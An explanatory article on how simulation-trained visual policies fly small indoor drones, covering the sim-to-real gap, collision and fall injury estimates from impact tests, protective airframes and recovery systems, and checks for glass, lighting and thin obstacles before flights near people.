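# Flying simulation-trained visual policies on small indoor drones: what can go wrong near people and obstacles, and how safety is assessed

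## How a drone learns to fly in simulation and what changes in a real room

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four propellers that steers by spinning them at different speeds. Many drones find their position by satellite outdoors, but that signal is weak or missing indoors, so a drone inspecting a plant room or searching a damaged building must navigate with the sensors it can carry. One approach is to steer the drone with a neural network, a program containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. A visual policy is a neural network that turns camera images into flight commands, sometimes also using the drone's speed or the direction of a goal. A policy is simulation-trained if its weights come only from simulated flights.

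Researchers have been flying real drones with networks trained in simulation for about ten years. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a network on computer-drawn corridors and then used it to fly a real quadrotor, with some collisions. Five years later, a University of Zurich group was using a simulation-trained network to fly a drone through forests and buildings at up to 40 km/h, according to Robohub's *Flying high-speed drones into the unknown with AI* (2021). By 2026, such a network fit on a 56-gram drone. A drone of this kind may cross one room without a collision and crash in the next, so anyone who wants to use it near people has to work out why it crashes and how often.

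### One control cycle

In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) built the 56-gram drone at Delft University of Technology from a Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor, and ran every step of its control cycle on board. The drone carries an event camera, in which each pixel outputs a signal only when its brightness changes, whereas an ordinary camera records whole pictures at fixed intervals. When the drone moves, the event camera's output is mostly the edges of objects.

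Every 20 milliseconds, the camera's software adds up these changes and shrinks the result to a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The network takes three recent grids and four numbers giving the direction of the goal, the drone's rate of turn and its speed. It outputs a turn rate of at most 1 radian (57 degrees) per second and a forward speed of at most 3.5 metres per second. The low-level flight controller, a conventional program on a separate chip, carries out these commands. It holds the drone at a fixed height and corrects the motors 500 times a second to keep it stable and on command.

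The network runs much more slowly than the controller. It issues 13.3 commands a second, and the controller follows each one for about 75 milliseconds. In the team's main simulated test, the drone moved towards its goal at about 2.4 metres per second, or about 18 centimetres per command. If an obstacle comes into view just after a command, the drone cannot respond to it until the next command.

Policies differ in how much of the flying they control. Sadeghi and Levine's network picks a direction by choosing one cell of a grid laid over the camera image. The network in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025) outputs a short series of positions ahead of the robot, which a simple controller turns into speeds. Some racing drones use networks that set total thrust and body rates (how fast the drone rolls, pitches and yaws), as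 human racing pilots do. In *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), a network commands the four motors directly. This allows very agile flight but removes the layer of conventional software between a bad output and the propellers. A network that commands only speed and turning can fly a stable drone into a wall, and one that commands the motors can also tip the drone over.

In the more traditional method, software builds a map of the surroundings from sensor readings, then plans a path through the free space. An assessor can open the map and check whether it includes a glass door, for example. A policy that goes straight from image to command produces no such map to inspect. Developers accept this loss to save weight and time. A common stereo depth camera weighs 72 grams, more than Ou and colleagues' entire drone, and the Zurich group regarded the time spent on mapping and planning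 as the obstacle to high speed. The two methods can also be combined. Suomela and colleagues' robot follows a series of photographs taken along the route beforehand, and the network handles only the stretch to the next photograph.

### Training in a simulator

In most simulators, a graphics program renders what the camera would record from the drone's current position. The policy chooses a command, a physics model calculates where the drone will be a fraction of a second later, and the cycle repeats. If the drone hits a wall, the simulator resets it and starts again.

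Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The simulator scores each flight, and the training program adjusts the weights to make commands that led to high scores more likely. Ou and colleagues' policy had to fly a drone across a simulated room 22 metres square, with obstacles in new places each time. The drone earned 5 points for every metre closer to the goal and 30 for arriving, and lost 10 for a crash. It also lost points for coming within 80 centimetres of an obstacle, and regained them by moving away. The direct penalty for a crash equalled the reward for two metres of progress, but a crash also ended the flight, so the drone could earn no more points. The score included no separate penalty for hitting or approaching a person, and none of the simulated obstacles moved.

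Ou and colleagues trained in 512 simulated rooms at once, for 40 million steps in total, in 34 minutes on one graphics card. Their simulator skips rendering and uses the positions of edges to calculate directly which pixels would respond. They estimate that the same training with rendered images would have taken about 200 days.

Imitation learning replaces the score with an expert to copy. The expert is usually another program, which can use information the network doesn't get. In Suomela and colleagues' simulator, the expert has the full layout of the building and follows the shortest path. The network receives only the last six camera images and a picture of the next point on the route, and it learns to predict the expert's next five moves. With plain copying, the expert never strays from the shortest path, so the network gets no examples of how to return to it. One small error then leads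 to a view that wasn't in the training data, where the network makes a larger error. A method called DAgger addresses this by letting the partly trained network do some of the steering during data collection, while the expert supplies the correct move for each position the robot reaches.

Sadeghi and Levine give several reasons to train in simulation. A network that learns by trial and error has to crash to learn what leads to crashes, and crashes break real quadrotors. A real quadrotor's battery also lasts only a short time. The simulator provides the exact distance to every wall, so a person doesn't have to add those labels, and it can return the drone to the same spot repeatedly to try every possible direction from there. Simulation also makes it practical to collect more data. When Suomela and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million real samples, it completed 44% of 63 test runs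 with a wheeled robot, compared with 22% for the same amount of simulated data. With 12 million simulated samples, it completed 75%. They attribute much of the gain to DAgger, which is impractical with real robots at that scale.

### From the simulator to a room

Zero-shot transfer means flying a simulation-trained policy on a real drone with no further training. Ou and colleagues did this in a laboratory hall they had filled with poles, boxes, plants and banners. The drone had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away without touching anything, and it succeeded in 14 of 17 flights. The team used ten seconds of real camera data, recorded by hand in an office, to match the simulated camera to the real one, but they did not train the policy on any real flights.

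The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real flight in images, sensors, physics and timing, and the resulting loss of performance. For example, a wall in Ou and colleagues' training rooms has an outline and a blank surface, but a real wall may have posters, panels and a window, whose edges also trigger the camera. About 15% of the grid was active in the training rooms, compared with 66% in a recording from a real flight. Differences in timing can do as much harm as differences in appearance. The Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition* describes a student team that moved its software to a competition drone built to the same specification as its own. The sensor delays varied too much, and the drone crashed in a test flight.

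Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. It can also affect policies trained without a simulator. Suomela and colleagues tested three earlier navigation systems, all trained on real recordings, on indoor routes where the lighting had changed since the route was photographed. Each system failed all 12 of its runs. The simulation-trained policy completed all 12, probably because its image-processing stage had already been trained on a wide range of pictures. Training on real data is therefore not enough to protect against distribution shift, and closing the blinds can be enough to make a previously safe room unfamiliar.

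### Why a simulated average says little about one room

Developers usually report how a policy performed over many simulated rooms or routes. Suomela and colleagues tested several versions of their policy on 2,500 simulated routes, then on the wheeled robot in 30 runs over ten real routes.

| Version of the policy | Success in simulation | Success on real routes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying of the expert | 87% | 23% |
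| DAgger, same image-processing stage | 91% | 80% |
| DAgger, a variant of that stage | 91% | 60% |
| DAgger, a stage trained only to classify pictures | 79% | 13% |

Plain copying and DAgger differed by four points in simulation and by 57 in real buildings, so the simulated scores alone gave little reason to prefer one to the other. The figures are weaker evidence about drones, because the team flew its policy on a drone over only two easy routes, at no more than 0.4 metres per second. The drone reached the goal on one route and missed it on the other.

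Bahnam and colleagues also found that their simulator predicted a racing drone's lap times well but was poor at predicting how often it would crash. Every control network had a success rate of around 90% in simulation. Some of the real crashes came from errors in the vision software's estimate of the drone's position, which the simulator did not model accurately.

Even with a perfect simulator, a policy's average success rate across many rooms would not show how well it flies in a particular one. A policy that completes 90% of its flights might fail one flight in ten in every room, or it might fail every flight in one room out of ten and none in the rest. Someone who plans to fly in one particular room needs to know which is true. Decoration alone can change whether a policy succeeds in a room. Ou and colleagues tested their policy in thirty simulated layouts with bare surfaces, then in the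 same layouts decorated as a sports hall, with floor markings, wall panels and windows. It completed 25 flights in the bare layouts and 21 in the decorated ones. The difference could be partly luck, but a comparison policy that received exact distances instead of camera events completed only one fewer flight in the decorated layouts, which suggests that the visual patterns caused the additional failures.

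Results from their real flights also varied by room. The drone completed all five flights among poles and boxes, five of six on a longer course with plants and screens, and four of six in a compact arena with tight passages, where both crashes happened in cluttered pockets. The 82% average understates the success rate in the easiest arena (100%) and overstates it in the hardest (67%). With so few flights, the order could be due to chance, though it matches what the team expected from the simulated tests.

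### What such drones could do by 2026

The best-known demonstration is a race in Abu Dhabi in which an autonomous drone from Delft beat three human world champions. The drone weighed just under a kilogram, flew two laps through eleven gates in 16.56 seconds and reached 100 km/h with one camera and no outside positioning system. The journal *Science Robotics* published an account of the win in October 2026. Bahnam and colleagues, who built the drone, date the race to 11 and 12 April 2025. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, gives November 2025, but ESA (2025) had already reported the win in July 2025.

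The system was not strictly a simulation-trained visual policy. The network that commanded the motors learned by reinforcement learning in simulation and then flew the real drone without further training. Its input, however, was not images but 24 numbers describing the drone's position and motion and the next gates. A separate network found the gates in the camera image. It had been trained on synthetic pictures and real, hand-labelled photographs in a ratio of seven to one. Other software then compared the gates in view with a map of the course to work out where the drone was.

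The race is therefore strong evidence that a small network trained in simulation can control a real drone at the limit of what its motors allow, but weak evidence that the drone would be safe in an unknown building. The drone knew where every gate stood, and its vision software depended on the gates' square shape, whereas an office has no gates or agreed course. A team could also crash and still win, because in the main event only its fastest time in 15 minutes counted. The winning network completed five of its seven flights. The team's most reliable network, which was also its slowest, completed 88% of 43 flights, and most of the mishaps were due to development or hardware problems. The most important result for people's safety came from a side event in which four autonomous drones flew together. The Delft drone had no means of detecting other aircraft and collided with one of them.

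The following season, in January 2026, a human won. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes a best-of-nine final between the pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute. Bernama reports that the last race ended when the drone struck a gate and failed to recover. The teams had been able to prepare in a way that a drone entering an unfamiliar kitchen cannot. According to TU Wien Informatics, whose students took part, entrants all flew identical drones and first went through two qualifying rounds and a five-week training phase.

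All of these flights used research or racing drones, so they do not show whether any indoor drone now on sale or in service uses learned visual control. The word "autonomous" on a data sheet does not show this either, because it is also used for drones that map their surroundings and plan a route instead of flying by a visual policy. A buyer has to ask the maker whether a neural network chooses the flight commands and, if so, what kind of flights it learned from. Without this information, the buyer cannot tell which of the failures described above to test for.

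## Estimating what a collision can do to a person

A small drone can hurt someone in four main ways: it can fly into them, it can hit something else and fall on them, its rotors can cut skin or injure an eye, and its battery can catch fire. An assessor can make a first estimate of the danger from the drone hitting or falling on someone from its mass, speed and height alone. Cuts, eye injuries and fires need separate checks, because even a drone too light to deliver a hard blow has spinning blades and a battery.

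### Energy in flight and in a fall

Estimates of collision harm usually start with the drone's kinetic energy, the energy it has because it is moving. This is ½mv², measured in joules (J), where m is the drone's mass in kilograms and v is its speed in metres per second. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the energy, while doubling the mass only doubles it. A drone that loses power and falls gains kinetic energy equal to mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and h is the height of the fall in metres.

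The 56-gram Delft drone flying at 2.4 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.056 × 2.4², or 0.16 J. The table compares this with the energies of heavier drones and with 14.9 J (11 foot-pounds), the lower of two limits in the US rules on flying over people. The higher limit is 33.9 J (25 foot-pounds).

| Case | Energy | Share of the 14.9 J limit |
|---|---|---|
| 56 g drone flying at 2.4 m/s | 0.16 J | 1% |
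| 500 g drone falling 2 m | 9.8 J | 66% |
| 1.279 kg drone flying at 5 m/s | 16 J | 107% |
| 1.279 kg drone falling 2 m | 25 J | 168% |

Indoors, a fall often carries more energy than a collision in level flight. A drone flying at 2.4 metres per second has the same kinetic energy as it would gain by falling 29 centimetres. The 1.279 kg drone would exceed 14.9 J in a fall of 1.2 metres, even from a hover, so a speed limit alone could not keep it below that figure. The energy of the impact depends on the drone's height above the person. A drone hovering at 2.5 metres would fall about 80 centimetres onto the head of an adult 1.7 metres tall, but about 2 metres onto a toddler sitting on the floor.

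If the drone is still moving forward when it starts to fall, its forward kinetic energy adds to the energy it gains in the fall. A 500-gram drone that clips a shelf at 2.4 metres per second and then drops 2 metres could hit with about 11 J. These estimates also assume the motors have stopped. A drone that has tipped over with its rotors running can drive itself downwards and hit harder.

### What the US limits measure

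The limits restrict how severe an injury a drone may cause, not how much energy it may carry. Under *Category 3 operations* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, a drone must not cause an injury as severe as one a rigid object would cause by transferring 25 foot-pounds of energy to a person. The Category 2 limit of 11 foot-pounds works the same way.

A drone rarely transfers all its energy to the person it hits. Some of it bends or breaks the drone's own parts, and some stays with the drone if it glances off and flies on. A drone that deforms may therefore carry more than 33.9 J and still pass, provided its maker can show that the resulting injury stays below the limit. This makes the calculation useful as a first screen. If a drone's highest possible energy in a given room is below 14.9 J, the impact itself is unlikely to exceed the lower limit. If it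 is above 14.9 J, the assessor needs impact tests of that model.

The Category 3 rule also requires that the drone have no exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin and no safety defects. An energy calculation can't show whether a drone meets these two conditions. Whether or not aviation law applies inside a building, the limits are a useful yardstick. They mark a level of injury that the regulator tolerates, so a drone that meets them can still hurt someone.

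### What impact tests have found

Much of the evidence comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drone safety for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's tests of 16 drones and other objects, such as batteries and wooden blocks, weighing between 0.34 and 6 kilograms. The group ran 133 impacts on crash-test dummies and 41 on cadavers. Of 33 high-speed drone impacts on cadavers, only one caused a visible bone injury. The team concluded that older estimates of the risk of death greatly overstated the danger from drones that deform on impact. Earlier ASSURE work had traced those estimates to studies of metal debris from missiles.

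However, researchers cannot observe concussion in a cadaver. The team thought concussion might be common in more energetic collisions, but had no validated way to predict it. The team also tried to test worst-case collisions, which were hard to produce. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville, which led the project, slight changes in the drone's angle or the point of contact reduced the injury.

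Campolettano, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, measured how much the point of contact matters. A pilot flew drones into the head of a dummy the size of an average man, and the team dropped others on it from 5.5 metres. The smallest drone, a 1.2 kg DJI Phantom 3, hit the head three times in flight. In one flight, a leg struck first and the drone tumbled away, giving the head a peak acceleration of 7 g (seven times gravity). In another, the centre of the drone hit the face and the peak was 72 g.

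The team used car-safety measures to estimate injury from these readings. One, the head injury criterion (HIC), takes the head's average acceleration over a short interval, in multiples of g, raises it to the power of 2.5 and multiplies it by the interval's length in seconds. The score is the highest result for any interval of up to 15 milliseconds, and US car tests require a score below 700. The direct hit to the face scored 59 and gave the highest estimated risk of serious neck injury of any flight, 11.6%. At its listed speed of 16 metres per second, a Phantom carries about 154 J, ten times the lower US limit, so the drone's total energy was a poor predictor of harm.

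Heavier drones produced much higher estimates of injury risk. When the team dropped an 11 kg model on the dummy, the median estimated risk of serious neck injury was 70%, and the estimate for some drops was 100%. These percentages are rough because the dummy's neck is stiffer than a person's, which probably inflates the neck loads, and because the risk formulas come from data on car occupants and American football players.

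Some tests have used lighter drones, closer to what someone might fly indoors. In *Experimental Investigation and Safety Classification Evaluation of Small Drone Collision with Humans*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) dropped three DJI models onto a seated dummy's head and compared the readings with standard limits for the head and neck. They gave their safest grade to drops in which every reading stayed below a quarter of its limit. The 430-gram drone earned this grade in falls of up to 4 metres, which is more than the height of most rooms. The 907-gram drone earned it only up to 1 metre, and the 4.53-kilogram drone only up to 10 centimetres.

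Their results also show why an assessor should consider both mass and energy. The 907-gram drone had about 98 J of energy after falling 11 metres, yet every reading stayed within its limit. The 4.53 kg drone reached the limit for neck compression after falling 1.6 metres, with about 71 J. It was heavy enough to keep pushing down on the neck, and its large, stiff battery hit the head first. The two smaller drones did the least harm when one of their arms hit first, because the arm bent and absorbed energy.

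These tests suggest that a drone of half a kilogram or less, flying at indoor speeds, is unlikely to break an adult's skull or neck. They are weaker evidence about concussion, because Bai and colleagues did not measure head rotation, a major cause of brain injury. They are weaker still for children, because both dummies represented an average adult man. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* (Khan and Brown, 2021) cites a published case in which a drone fractured a 13-year-old's skull.

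### Cuts, eye injuries and fires

The energy of the whole drone is a poor measure of the harm its rotors can do, because the blades move much faster than the drone. A blade's tip speed is π times the rotor's diameter times the number of turns per second. A 10-centimetre rotor turning 200 times a second has a tip speed of 63 metres per second, about 26 times the flight speed of the Delft drone. The rotors must hold up the drone's weight even when it hovers, so they are dangerous to touch whether the drone is moving at walking speed or staying still.

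*UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation* (Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues, 2016), ASSURE's first study, linked each type of injury to a different property of the drone. Blunt injury depends mainly on kinetic energy, and cuts on rotor diameter. Penetration depends on energy density, the energy divided by the contact area, so a small, sharp fragment can do damage out of proportion to its weight. In one test by Campolettano and colleagues, an arm of the 11 kg drone hit the dummy's face and broke off. The HIC score was only 12, but a piece of propeller lodged in the dummy's skin.

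Hospital records show a similar pattern. Khan and Brown searched ten years of reports from a sample of US emergency departments and found 26 children with drone-related injuries. Eleven had cuts, and seven had bruises or grazes. Fifteen had injuries to the head or face. Hospitals treated and discharged 24 of the children and admitted two, including a 21-month-old whose cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, was cut when a drone hit it. Nine of the 26 were not hit by a drone, and most of those nine got hurt while chasing one or trying to retrieve it from a tree or roof. A building manager can reduce that risk by telling people to leave a stranded drone alone.

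Twenty-six cases are too few to give reliable percentages, and they cannot give an injury rate without a count of flights. Khan and Brown also studied only recreational drones flown by people. None of the injury studies described here involved a drone controlled by a learned policy, so they show what a drone can do to a person but not how often one flown by a visual policy would injure someone.

The usual impact tests can miss eye injuries. ASTM's *F3389/F3389M-21* (2021), a standard test method for drone impacts, assumes that a blunt blow to the head is the most likely cause of serious injury or death. That is reasonable for a heavy drone falling outdoors, but when a drone of a few hundred grams flies at face height, a propeller blade striking an eye may be the more likely serious injury. A good result in a head-impact test does not rule that out.

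Most small drones use lithium polymer batteries, which can burn if a crash damages them. Arterburn and colleagues found in 2016 that many manufacturers used battery tests designed for consumer electronics, often with forces and energies unlike those of a drone crash, and they called for more research on fire. Impact tests may also leave out the fire hazard. Campolettano and colleagues, for example, replaced the batteries with equal weights in their drop tests to avoid starting a fire. Batteries can also injure people without a crash. Khan and Brown's records include a three-month-old who inhaled smoke after a drone battery exploded in the house.

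### What the airframe can prevent

Low mass is the most dependable protection against a hard blow because it reduces the energy of both flight impacts and falls without relying on sensors or software. A speed limit reduces only the energy of flight impacts. Slowing the 1.279 kg drone from 5 to 2.5 metres per second cuts that energy from 16 J to 4 J, but a 2-metre fall still delivers 25 J. Flying lower shortens the fall but can bring the rotors level with people's faces.

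A speed limit also needs something other than the policy to enforce it. A conventional flight controller can reject commands that would exceed the limit, but the Delft racer has no such controller between its network and its motors.

**Guards and cages.** A guard around the edge of a rotor keeps the blade tips away from walls and from hands approaching from the side, but fingers and hair can still reach the blades from above or below. A cage surrounds the whole drone but adds weight. In *Assessing Head Injury of Civilian UAV Safety Systems*, Hettel, Eslamiat and colleagues (2025) tested a spherical cage of carbon-fibre rods with flexible joints. They dropped a small drone from 4.48 metres onto a spring-mounted plate that stood in for a head and neck, 10 times with the cage and 10 times without.

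The cage raised the estimated head injury. It stayed largely intact but absorbed little of the energy, because the rod connecting it to the drone punched through the drone's frame. The cage also weighed 0.68 kilograms, which added about 30 J to the energy of the fall, nearly as much as the higher US limit. The injury scores are doubtful because the team recorded acceleration only every 50 milliseconds and probably missed the peaks. In Bai and colleagues' tests, head acceleration peaked after about one millisecond. The team also did not test whether the cage protects people from the rotors. Its triangular openings had sides of about 14 to 15 centimetres, wide enough for a hand, and the blades were only 25 millimetres inside.

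A soft part lowers the peak force of a collision by spreading the impact over a longer time. In *On the Design, Control, and Experimental Evaluation of a Soft, VLM-Driven Reconfigurable*, Strikou, Saucedo and colleagues (2026) fitted a 1.3 kg drone with rubbery bumpers that unfold when a vision model detects an obstacle. In collisions with a foam wall at 1.3 metres per second, the bumpers reduced the peak force by 33%, from 69 to 46 newtons. The paper's headline figure is a 79% reduction, but it compares a collision at 1.1 metres per second with the bumpers unfolded to one at 1.6 metres per second with them folded. The faster drone had about twice the energy, so part of the 79% reduction came from the lower speed.

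The bumpers leave the drone uncovered above and below, and its single camera sees only what is ahead. They take about two seconds to deploy after the system detects an obstacle, and in that time a drone flying at 2.4 metres per second travels almost 5 metres. If poor light stops a visual policy from detecting a person, it may also stop the bumpers from opening, a problem that a permanently extended bumper avoids.

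Permanently flexible arms are another option. *HoLoArm* (Pham, Eschmann and colleagues, 2026) dropped two 670-gram drones, one rigid and one with soft arms, onto a plate over an electronic scale. The soft drone's peak readings were 27% to 31% lower in falls of 1 to 3 metres. The readings are useful only for comparing the two designs, because the scale was probably too slow to capture the real peaks. It showed a peak of 17 newtons for the rigid drone in a 1-metre fall, but a force that small would take about 40 centimetres to stop the drone, far more than a rigid frame can deform.

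FlexiQuad, a 405-gram drone from ETH Zurich, has a flexible frame made of a thin ring of glass fibre. The motors and batteries sit around the ring, and there is no central body. ETH Zurich's *New flexible drone can withstand collisions* (2026) explains that the frame gives way sideways in a collision but stays stiff enough vertically to fly. In *Bioinspired Soft Quadrotors Jointly Unlock Agility, Squeezability, and Collision Resilience*, Girardi, Maquignaz and Mintchev (2025) report that the drone survived head-on collisions at 3 and 4.5 metres per second without damage. In simulated glancing collisions, it reduced the peak load by a factor of up to 39 compared with a rigid drone of the same mass.

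The team measured these loads to find out whether the drone would survive, not whether a person would be hurt. A softer frame should also be gentler on whatever it hits, but nobody has confirmed this with a dummy. The rotors remain a hazard because the blades extend past the frame, making the whole drone 254 millimetres wide while the ring is 216 millimetres across.

**Recovery after a collision.** An undamaged drone can still fall if its autopilot loses control. In *REFLEX*, Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026) flew a 371-gram version of FlexiQuad into a wooden panel at 5 metres per second, and a standard autopilot recovered in only 1 of 14 trials. The impact reversed the drone's direction so suddenly that the software estimating its speed rejected correct measurements as errors. In one trial, the software estimated a speed near zero while the drone was flying backwards at more than 4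 metres per second.

REFLEX switches control to a small neural network that levels the drone without the faulty estimate, using only acceleration, rotation and the direction of gravity. Meanwhile, other software resets the estimate. The network was trained in simulation, mostly from starting points measured in 47 real collisions. With REFLEX, the drone recovered in 19 of 22 trials at 5 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, it recovered in 9 of 11 trials, compared with 10 of 15 for the standard autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

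Preventing the fall is worthwhile because the drone would gain 5.5 J by falling from the test height of 1.5 metres, more than the 4.6 J it carries when flying at 5 metres per second. But the tests relied on equipment that an ordinary room lacks. Motion capture, a set of fixed cameras that track the drone precisely, supplied its position and speed. An external system that had been given the wall's location switched REFLEX on as the drone reached the wall. All the collisions were nearly head-on with a flat panel. In one series of 15 recoveries, the drone drifted within a space 2.2 metres long, 1.4 metres wide and 1.5 metres high while the network was in control, and came within 30 centimetres of the floor. In a furnished room, it could have hit something else.

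Recovery also keeps the rotors turning beside whatever the drone hit. That is usually the right response to a wall, but after hitting a person it may be safer to stop the motors and let the drone drop. A 2-metre fall would give the 56-gram drone 1.1 J of kinetic energy, the REFLEX drone 7.3 J and the 1.279 kg drone 25 J. REFLEX uses neither a camera nor a contact sensor, so it responds the same way to hitting a person as to hitting a wall.

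## Finding where a real room differs from the simulator

The drone mostly determines how badly a collision hurts someone, but how often collisions happen depends largely on how the room differs from the simulator. An assessor can look for many of those differences before the first flight. Several of them appeared in one of the earliest sets of indoor flights with a simulation-trained policy.

### The CAD2RL flights

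Sadeghi and Levine used CAD2RL, their 2016 network trained on computer-drawn hallways, to fly a drone in two buildings at the University of California, Berkeley. The network scored each cell in a 41 by 41 grid over the camera image by how well the drone could be expected to stay clear of obstacles if it headed that way. The drone flew towards the highest-scoring cell at a constant speed.

In the first stage of training, the network learned to predict whether there was an obstacle within 1 metre in each of the 1,681 directions. In the second stage, the simulator placed a virtual drone at random positions, tried every direction from each one, and let the current policy fly on for a few steps. Each step earned up to one point, with fewer points close to an obstacle, and a collision ended the flight. The network learned to predict the total points for each direction. This taught it about places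 such as dead ends, where the first metre is clear but there is no way through.

The team flew Parrot Bebop drones with the full network and with a baseline that had completed only the first stage.

| Building and network | Distance | Time | Collisions | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Hall, baseline | 162.5 m | 12.01 min | 13 | 12.5 m |
| Cory Hall, CAD2RL | 163.8 m | 11.95 min | 6 | 27.3 m |
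| Sutardja Dai Hall, baseline | 53.5 m | 4.02 min | 7 | 7.6 m |
| Sutardja Dai Hall, CAD2RL | 54.8 m | 4.18 min | 4 | 13.7 m |

With the full network, the drone collided about half as often as with the baseline. It still hit something about once every two minutes in Cory Hall and once a minute in Sutardja Dai Hall, at an average speed of only 0.2 metres per second. Ten collisions are too few to estimate these rates precisely.

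The same network did far better in simulation. In a textured 3D scan of a Cory Hall hallway, about 40% of 60 simulated flights covered 1.2 kilometres without a collision. The real drone averaged 27 metres between collisions in that building. The scanned hallway and the real route may not have been the same, but a difference this large suggests that things the scan left out, such as moving air and the drone's own drift, caused many of the real collisions.

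Sadeghi and Levine give three reasons why Sutardja Dai Hall was harder. Its hallway was about 2 metres wide instead of 3, its walls were glossy and had no texture, and its air currents were stronger. All three changed at once, so the flights can't show how much each contributed.

The best-known crash happened in a separate demonstration. The drone flew from a hallway into a lounge, adjusted its height and passed through an opening in a wall, then flew into a glass door that reflected the hallway behind the drone. The training hallways had contained nothing like this door. The simulator pasted pictures of glass onto some walls, but they did not reflect the room. A policy whose maker claims to have trained it with "varied materials" may therefore have had no training with reflections.

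### Appearance and lighting

A visual policy learns which patterns of light and colour are associated with open space, so a change in lighting or decoration can alter its commands even though the walls have not moved.

Low, Adang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUS VIDE*, measured this on a real drone. They built their simulator by Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a real scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs and can then render it from new viewpoints. Their policy learned one 15-second route that went through a gate, under a ladder and up to a monitor. The team flew it five times under each of these conditions:

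| Change to the scene or drone | Flights completed as planned | Average distance off route | Share of route flown within 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 17 cm | 96% |
| Light reduced to 40% | 4 of 5 | 24 cm | 64% |
| Four people moving in view | 5 of 5 | 19 cm | 86% |
| Objects removed or covered | 0 of 5 | 49 cm | 25% |
| 350 g payload | 5 of 5 | 20 cm | 80% |
| Gust from a leaf blower | 5 of 5 | 20 cm | 82% |

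In dim light, the policy had trouble distinguishing dark objects from the background, and the drone turned away from the black monitor it should have faced. When the team reduced the light below 40%, the drone consistently drifted off course from the start. A policy that works in one dimmed setting may therefore fail completely in a slightly darker one.

Removing the gate, ladder and monitor and covering the pillars with white cloth did more harm than dimming the lights. The drone had minor collisions with the pillars and flew too low. It still reached the end of the route in four of five flights, but facing the wrong way. This policy was trained in a single scene, so it could rely on particular objects as landmarks. A policy trained in many rooms should rely on them less.

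In *GaussFly*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a policy in 20 real flights in the room it had trained on and 20 in a second room. It reached the goal in 16 flights in the first room and 13 in the second. In simulation, it had succeeded 84% of the time in the second room, under a stricter definition of success. As expected, the policy did worse in the second room than in the first, and worse there in real flights than in simulation, but 20 flights per room are too few to establish either difference.

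An assessor can check how the room's appearance affects the policy without flying the drone. Someone carries the drone along the planned route with its propellers off, recording from its own camera, at the brightest and darkest times of intended use. The developer then runs the policy on the recordings and compares its commands at the same positions in each. If the commands differ much, the operating conditions need a minimum and maximum light level. The check is worth repeating whenever someone rearranges the room.

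### Glass, mirrors and bare walls

Clear glass and mirrors are hard for a drone's camera to detect because the image shows the room behind the glass or the reflection in the mirror. A bare wall causes a milder version of this problem because it has few details from which to judge distance.

Adding a depth sensor doesn't necessarily help a drone detect glass. A stereo camera finds distance by matching details between two images, and clean glass has almost none to match. Light from a laser or time-of-flight sensor can pass through the pane or bounce away at an angle. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes how these failures lead to wrong maps and possible collisions. Its solution, on a quadrotor weighing less than 300 grams, combines a time-of-flight camera with an ultrasonic sensor. *Saranga* (2026) tested ultrasound on a palm-sized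 drone among walls of clear plastic film less than 0.02 millimetres thick, which a high-frequency radar could not detect. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), the drone looks for possible panes and plans deliberate contact with them. This method shows how hard it is to confirm by sight that glass is present, but it would be a poor choice when someone is behind a glass door.

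The typical sign in flight is that the drone collides at full speed without first turning or braking, because the policy was steering towards what looked like open space.

Before flying, the assessor should list every window, mirror, screen and glossy panel at flight height, including doors that are sometimes open. The assessor can then place the drone on a stand 1 or 2 metres from each surface, first square on and then at an angle, and compare its depth reading with a tape measure. If the policy uses only an ordinary camera, the assessor can instead compare its commands there with its commands in front of a patterned wall at the same distance. If the drone fails to detect a surface, the building manager can cover the surface with opaque film or a curtain, or keep the drone out of that room.

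### Thin and irregular objects

Cables, chair legs and plant stems fill only a few pixels, and most policies shrink the image before using it. *Flow-Aided Flight Through Dynamic Clutters From Point To Motion* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its software divides the full circle around the drone into 36 columns of 10 degrees, each 35 centimetres wide at a distance of 2 metres. The software keeps the nearest distance in each column, so the policy treats a cable as if it filled the column's full width. Averaging the distances would hide the cable by blending its distance with that of the wall behind it.

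This works only if the sensor registers the cable. *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a lidar-guided drone sometimes failed to avoid thin obstacles in real flights. The simulator had left out the invalid readings that real lidars produce.

Like thin objects, objects with gaps can be hard to avoid. The gaps in a plant or a chair can look like a way through. A pole has two clear edges and no gaps, which may be why Ou and colleagues' drone did better among poles than among plants and screens. In flight, the signs of this problem are a late swerve or a rotor catching on an object the drone had almost passed.

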